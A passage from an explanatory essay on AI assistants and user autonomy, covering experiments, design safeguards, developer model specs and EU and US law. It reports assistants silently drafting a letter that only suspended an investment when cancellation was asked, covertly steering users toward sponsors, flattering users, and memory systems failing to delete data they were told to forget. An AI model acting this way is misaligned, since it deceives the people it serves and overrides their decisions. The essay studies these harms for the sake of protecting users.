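| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 86.7% | 11.7% |

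People in the last group could read the whole letter and ask for changes, yet 45 of the 60 sent the version that did not cancel. They were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

Of those 45 people, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 said that they still wanted to cancel. Those 11 seem the clearest victims, though some people with the obedient assistant also sent letters that contradicted their final view. In that group, 53 of 60 people sent a cancellation letter and 26 of 60 later said they preferred suspension, so at least 19 sent a letter they ended up disagreeing with. Participants evidently weren't very attached to their imaginary decision. The evidence is firmer that most people sent whatever letter the assistant had drafted, which is worrying for anyone who delegates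 real correspondence.

Personal knowledge did not measurably add to the assistant's influence. Slightly fewer people sent a letter when the assistant cited their own reason than when it questioned them without citing it, but the difference could easily be chance. People whose decision the assistant questioned sent letters less often, perhaps partly because they had to repeat their request before receiving a draft. All the history came from a single session, so it is unknown whether a year of stored memories would make lock-in worse.

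Users may also want an assistant to hold them to an earlier wish. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and they were delighted. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, wanted the same kind of help. This kind of help may be the best everyday example of an assistant strengthening someone's autonomy, because the user made the rule and the assistant enforced it. But the same refusal would have infuriated the programmer if they had been facing a deadline, so users also need a way to withdraw the rule.

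### Self-control and remote control

One theory explains both the gains and the losses in autonomy. Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that autonomy is self-control. For Dennett, controlling something means being able to put it into whichever of its possible states one wants. People have many *degrees of freedom*, or ways they could act, and are autonomous to the extent that they manage these themselves. A person whose degrees of freedom are managed by someone else is under remote control.

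Catena and colleagues argue that a recommender system can increase its user's self-control by acting as a filter, but can also act as a remote control that "clamps" some of the user's degrees of freedom. Suppose the Denver user has 400 vacancies to consider and time to read 20. If she sets the filter and can change it, she has more control over her search than she would have had alone, even though she sees only a twentieth of the jobs. If the provider secretly removes every employer that hasn't paid it, she still sees 20 vacancies, but she can't get back the ones it removed. Generative models can also increase people's freedom by producing new material as well as choosing among existing options, which Catena and colleagues think could support creative autonomy.

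This account works well for Yang's substituted letter, because participants could still decide whether to press "send" but had lost much of their control over what they were sending. The account seems to work less well for an assistant that changes what its user wants. Once Alice's assistant has soothed away her worries about her health, she may control her eating as well as anyone, but the problem is what she now uses that control for.

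### What control over an assistant requires

In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) start from the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so its behaviour changes when those reasons change. *Tracing* means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands the system and can fairly answer for its behaviour.

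For a personal assistant, they turn these conditions into four requirements. If an assistant were negotiating the Minneapolis job, they might look like this:

- The user knows what the assistant should do and what it must not do. It may ask for a higher salary, for instance, but never mention her father's falls.
- She can understand its course of action and ask about it, such as why it proposed a later starting date.
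- She or someone else can observe its decisions and step in, ideally before it turns down an offer.
- She knows where its actions are leading and what the consequences will be.

These requirements conflict with much of what makes an assistant useful. Kuilman and colleagues ask whether an assistant should follow the user's current preferences or idealised ones, meaning what she would want with more time and knowledge. Idealised preferences may lead to better decisions, but she will find those decisions harder to understand. If the assistant rejects a job that she likes, she can't easily tell whether she missed something or it made a mistake, and she may accept the result because she assumes it knows better. Current preferences are easier to check, but following them can keep her in bad routines, and the assistant may not keep up as her wishes change. Checking every decision would solve the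 problem, but she would then have little reason to use an assistant.

An assistant may also be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control. Kuilman and colleagues describe an assistant that leaves out flights because other people's interests outweigh its user's wish to arrive quickly. Personalisation complicates responsibility too, because the more a user has shaped an assistant, the more reasonable it may seem to blame her for what it does.

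They conclude that nobody can yet turn these requirements into a full design, because companies haven't settled what personal assistants are for or how much they should do. That seems right for an assistant that manages someone's whole life, but too pessimistic for narrower ones, since it isn't hard to specify what an assistant that books train tickets for under $100 should and shouldn't do. However, Yang's experiment suggests that even a narrow assistant needs more than an approval button, because most people approved a letter that didn't do what they had asked.

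People also differ in how well they can use such controls. Kuilman and colleagues expect assistants to help some users and create barriers for others, depending on their knowledge, time, circumstances and willingness to share data. McCord expects people who are used to deliberating to treat choice engines as tools, and others to let the engines decide for them. If they are right, the same assistant could make one user more autonomous and another less, and the people who most need help with a decision may be the least able to notice when that help is poor.

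## What protects a user's judgment, and does it work?

If users can't reliably tell when an assistant is steering them, the most useful protections would work whether or not users notice the steering. Most rules now in force only give users information and leave them to act on it. In experiments, this has helped only when the information was new to them. Some designs make people think harder, but they tend to make an assistant slower or more complicated to use.

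### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults. Each person talked to a chatbot instructed to use facts to win them over to a policy without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

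| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Showing people the chatbot's instructions did tell them something new, and it halved the effect. The remaining effect isn't necessarily a failure, since some of the chatbot's facts may have been good reasons to change one's mind. But this kind of notice works only if companies report their instructions truthfully, and people might stop reading it after seeing it many times.

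Labels on written messages have done no better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some saw a label naming either an AI or a human expert as the author, and almost all of them believed it. Neither label changed how persuasive the message was.

Telling people that a message is tailored to them doesn't seem to help either. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people political adverts that did or didn't suit their personality. In three studies, people rated the matching adverts as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning that an advert seemed written to appeal to them made no meaningful difference. Ratings of adverts are only indirect evidence about assistants, but participants in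 the stock-ranking experiment noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings. People may not think worse of an argument just because it fits them.

People can learn to spot targeted adverts. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points more accurate at identifying adverts aimed at them. The experiments didn't test whether this made the adverts less persuasive.

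*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the obvious remedy for commercial steering, which is to label what is sponsored. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Labelling these books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce a conversational assistant's success in promoting them. The labels were less effective than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, perhaps because they showed which books someone had paid to promote, but not that the assistant had instructions to argue for them. People may also care less about being persuaded to choose a book than about being persuaded to support a policy.

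A warning can instead come while the assistant is steering the user. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026, *AI Watchdog*) built a separate program that reads a conversation and alerts the user to tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In their study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant that used these tactics. People followed the assistant's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time without the program and 53.7% of the time with warnings during the conversation. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning had a reliable effect.

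Participants in that experiment could also flag suspicious replies, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at flagging manipulation. Each group had about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that favoured sponsored products. When the user's message asked for a comparison, the average share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in ten open-source models, and from 53% to zero in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These are old models, and a company could presumably instruct a newer one to slant the comparison too. Still, the Denver user could easily ask for five banks' interest rates side by side before asking which bank to choose.

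### Thinking before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

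| Design | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |

The forcing functions reduced the harm from bad advice but left overall accuracy about the same, so people must have done worse when the advice was good. Calculating from the table gives about 67% correct on those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Whether the forcing functions are worth using depends on how harmful the AI's mistakes are. When a decision depends on personal preferences, there may be no mistake to catch, but someone who has already written down what she wants can compare the advice with that.

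People found the forcing functions more complex, but were not significantly less willing to use them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) later summarised this in stronger terms, reporting that people often found the most effective designs "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a developer who chose a design by its ratings could easily choose the wrong one. The forcing functions also seemed to benefit mainly people who enjoy thinking hard.

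Thinking first takes time, which people don't always have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 participants a set of documents, some of them unreliable, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a local issue. The researchers varied how much time participants had and when they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

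| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start. With thirty minutes, those who began alone tended to do better, although none of the differences between individual groups in the last column was statistically significant. In the thirty-minute groups, people who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. They also remembered the documents reasonably well, whereas people who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it.

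This suggests that the Denver user should read the job offer and write down her own reasons before asking the assistant what she has missed. If the offer expires in ten minutes, she should probably ask the assistant straight away.

### Feedback instead of a recommendation

An assistant can also respond to a user's reasoning without recommending anything. Koon calls such tools "pre-conclusive" because they contribute before the user reaches a conclusion and leave it to them. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary advice. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio of funds for an imaginary cautious client. In one round, GPT-4o recommended trades. In another, participants wrote out their plan and GPT-4o added comments that pointed out gaps but generally didn't name funds to buy.

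Feedback and recommendations produced similar investment results. Portfolios gained an average of three countries with feedback and 2.3 with recommendations, but recommendations improved balance across industries slightly more. The researchers ran no significance tests on such a small group.

In a study by Reicherts and colleagues, 86% of participants felt confident in their investment decisions after getting recommendations, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the investments had done. With feedback, both figures were 67%. The researchers interpret the gap after recommendations as a sign of over-reliance on them.

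Feedback can also make people overconfident, especially when it confirms what they already think. One participant said, "if the AI assistant has confirmed my thought, then I will be overconfident". Another admitted to looking for sentences that supported their strategy. Research on sycophancy makes this a reasonable worry, but the evidence here comes from interview remarks. Measured confidence was higher with recommendations than with feedback.

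Eleven people preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the feedback. The split was about as even when people compared ordinary replies with ones that gave fewer verdicts. The feedback round took about twice as long, and some participants found typing out their plan annoying, though others valued being made to think. The feedback seemed most useful to people who were still making up their minds, while those who had worked hardest on their plans tended to dismiss criticism. An assistant that waits for a user's view may therefore work best if it asks for a rough one.

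### Seeing and correcting the user model

An assistant could also show people what it has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot with a panel that shows guesses about the user, such as their gender and education, made by probing the chatbot's internal states. Users could change a guess and get a new answer. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 out of 7), though five found it uncomfortable.

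The controls let users see that the assistant's answers changed with the gender or socioeconomic status they set, which they would otherwise have had no way to find out. One man who set his socioeconomic status to "low" and asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one. One woman was sad to find that she got better answers after setting her gender to male.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its guesses were. That trust could be misplaced, because an assistant that correctly guesses the Denver user's age may still be wrong about her savings. The study did not test whether the panel made the chatbot less influential.

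Commercial assistants offer more limited controls over what they store. *Promptile* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users can delete memories, turn memory off or use temporary chats, but that people often have an incomplete idea of what AI systems remember. Users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) felt powerless and uninformed. Some wanted to edit memories themselves or set a date for deleting them.

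Telling an assistant to forget something may not work. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, asked AI agents using five different memory systems to delete or correct stored facts. The best system erased 47% of the facts, the next best erased 19%, and the other three erased none. No system made more than 4% of the requested corrections. When users asked what was in memory, the answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy.

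These were research set-ups, not ChatGPT or Gemini, and some failed because the researchers' software didn't connect to the system's deletion function. Even the best one only hid a deleted memory from searches and kept it in a log. If the Denver user tells her assistant to forget that she worries about money and it says it has, she should check the settings page.

Rules that apply before anything is stored worked better. Goel and colleagues gave one system a filter that followed users' instructions about what to keep. The system might recall every fact users had asked it not to keep when it had no filter, but it recalled at most 16% of them with the filter. The filtered system also lost about 16% of the facts users had allowed.

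### Testing models before release

Developers can measure how much a model influences people before releasing it to the public. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation experiments. The company has released the materials so that others can run the same tests. The tests require human participants because counting a model's manipulative tactics doesn't reliably show how much it influences people, as Akbulut and colleagues found.

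Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers harmful manipulation. The company is concerned about models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A bank's assistant that steers customers towards the bank's own accounts would probably be far too mild to count. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

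OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent policy in April 2025, a change that some critics quoted by Fortune (2025) singled out. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, including rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Testing before release is also limited because businesses build products on models they didn't make. If a business later adds an instruction to the system prompt to favour a sponsor, the model developer's tests won't have covered it.

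### What developers say their models will do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave. On influence, the two are broadly similar.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) | Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The assistant should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own | Claude should change minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and argument, and never exploit psychological weaknesses |
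| Dependence | The assistant should support users' ties to other people, even if they treat it as a companion | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
| Autonomy | The assistant may raise concerns but should leave users' decisions to them | Claude should respect people's choices about their own lives and encourage independent thinking |

Anthropic's test for reliance resembles Frankfurt's account of autonomy and has the same weakness, since a person may endorse a dependence that the assistant encouraged. The hidden sponsor is a harder case for both companies, because the agenda comes from a business and not from the model. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not use it against users' basic interests. It is unclear whether recommending a decent job without disclosing that it is sponsored would break that rule.

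These documents describe aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) admits, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. Outsiders can read a rule, test the model against it and publish any violations. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. However, outsiders can't see the instructions that businesses add or the full details of training. They also can't easily compare what the same assistant tells thousands of users with different stored memories, which would reveal selective flattery.

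### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act deal with manipulation. They have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), an AI system is illegal if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
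- Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The prohibition applies only if the aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour and significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

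A company could break these rules without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. For instance, its assistant might have learned harmful flattery from user ratings. The European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, explain how it interprets the terms but do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, the rules do not cover lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Unemployment and heavy debt are treated as economic situations that a system might exploit. Loneliness does not count under (b), because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under (a). Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is and how many people it affects.

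Here is how Article 5(1)(a) might have applied to the honest assistant and the one with a secret deal with a recruiter if the Minneapolis job offer had been made in the EU.

| Requirement | Honest advice, tailored to her | The same advice with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | No, because it gives true reasons openly | Arguably deceptive, because she thinks the assistant is neutral |
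| Impaired ability to decide | No | Arguably, because she lacks a fact she needs to judge the advice |
| A different decision | Possibly, as with any good argument | Only if neutral advice would have led her to refuse |
| Significant harm | No | Not if the job suits her |

The last requirement, significant harm, is probably enough to exclude the sponsored advice from the prohibition. The company misled her, but she would live near her father and pay less rent, and a regulator could not easily call that significant harm. The prohibition could apply if the assistant had talked her out of a secure job and into one that the company knew was about to disappear. Article 5(1)(b) would be relevant if the company had targeted her because she was deep in debt, but it also requires significant harm.

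Small harms spread across many people are a harder case. A sponsor might cost each of a million savers €40 a year in lost interest. The total is €40 million a year, but the loss is hardly significant to any one saver. The guidelines let regulators consider scale, so regulators could try to argue that the combined harm is significant. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure harms below the Act's threshold partly because small individual harms can add up.

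### Other rights and rules

Older EU consumer law may be more useful for ordinary shopping. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. That fits an assistant that recommends a bank account because of a secret payment, but it fits the job offer less well because taking a job isn't a purchase.

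The European Commission wants to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so the act does not yet protect anyone.

EU data-protection law gives people rights over profiles of them, including inferred traits. A user can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased. They can always refuse profiling for direct marketing, and can object to some other kinds. The law also limits decisions made entirely by machine, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects, and advice that a person is free to ignore usually won't qualify.

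These rights suit a written note such as "worries about money" much better than a guess that exists only inside the model while it writes a reply, because there may be no record to correct afterwards. A right to erasure also depends on software that can erase data, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest developers shouldn't assume theirs can.

New York and California have led US states in regulating companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and to give regular break reminders to users they know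 are minors. People injured by violations can sue.

California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may include some general assistants with memory. But these laws address self-harm and emotional attachment much more than biased advice. The reminders they require resemble the label that made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They may still help with attachment, which that experiment didn't measure.

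A 2025 Utah law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to addressing hidden sponsors. It requires these chatbots to identify adverts and disclose who is behind them, and bars companies from basing targeted adverts on what users confide. If the same rules covered every assistant, the recruiter's deal would be hard to keep secret.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would regulate the relationship between companies and users instead of specific techniques of influence. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties like those a lawyer owes a client. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) developed this into a *duty of loyalty*, which would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues (2020) argued that AI assistants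 should be similarly loyal to their users.

This duty would handle the recruiter case much more simply than Article 5 does. The company would breach the duty by secretly taking money to influence advice that the user believes is for her benefit. Nobody would have to show that the assistant used a manipulative technique, that she would otherwise have refused, or that Minneapolis was bad for her. The honest assistant could still use all the same information about her father and her debts, because it would do so on her behalf.

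Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that makes its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users without giving up its business. This objection seems strong against vague promises of loyalty but weaker against a law with specific prohibitions, since companies have to obey many laws that cost their shareholders money.

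Another difficulty is that professionals can often get round a conflict of interest by disclosing it and obtaining consent. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they inflated their advice more, and people didn't discount it enough. A duty of loyalty that a company could satisfy with a line in its terms of service would therefore give users little protection.

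### Can protection be paternalistic?

A duty to serve users' best interests requires someone to decide what those interests are. If Alice makes conflicting requests about unhealthy food, for example, a duty of loyalty doesn't determine which one her assistant should honour. The same objection applies to designs that make people think. An adult who wants a quick verdict on her loan, but first has to wait 30 seconds or answer three questions, is held to someone else's idea of how she should make decisions.

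This objection is much weaker against a ban on secret sponsors, because the user can still take sponsored advice as long as she knows it is sponsored. A compulsory delay overrides her choice, so it needs a better justification, such as high stakes or good evidence that people her age are often misled. A default that she can turn off falls in between, but companies that measure success by user satisfaction would have a strong incentive to make the setting easy to find.

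Protecting vulnerable people also tends to require more information about everyone. To treat minors, people in debt or people becoming dependent differently, an assistant has to identify them, which means building a more intimate model of each user. It would sometimes mistake adults who write like teenagers for minors, and overlook people in trouble who write as though nothing were wrong.

Users can avoid some of this by setting their own rules, as the programmer did when he or she asked an assistant not to write complete code. The Denver user could ask the assistant not to make recommendations about her job until she has written down her own view, though she might well find the rule tiresome and drop it within a week.
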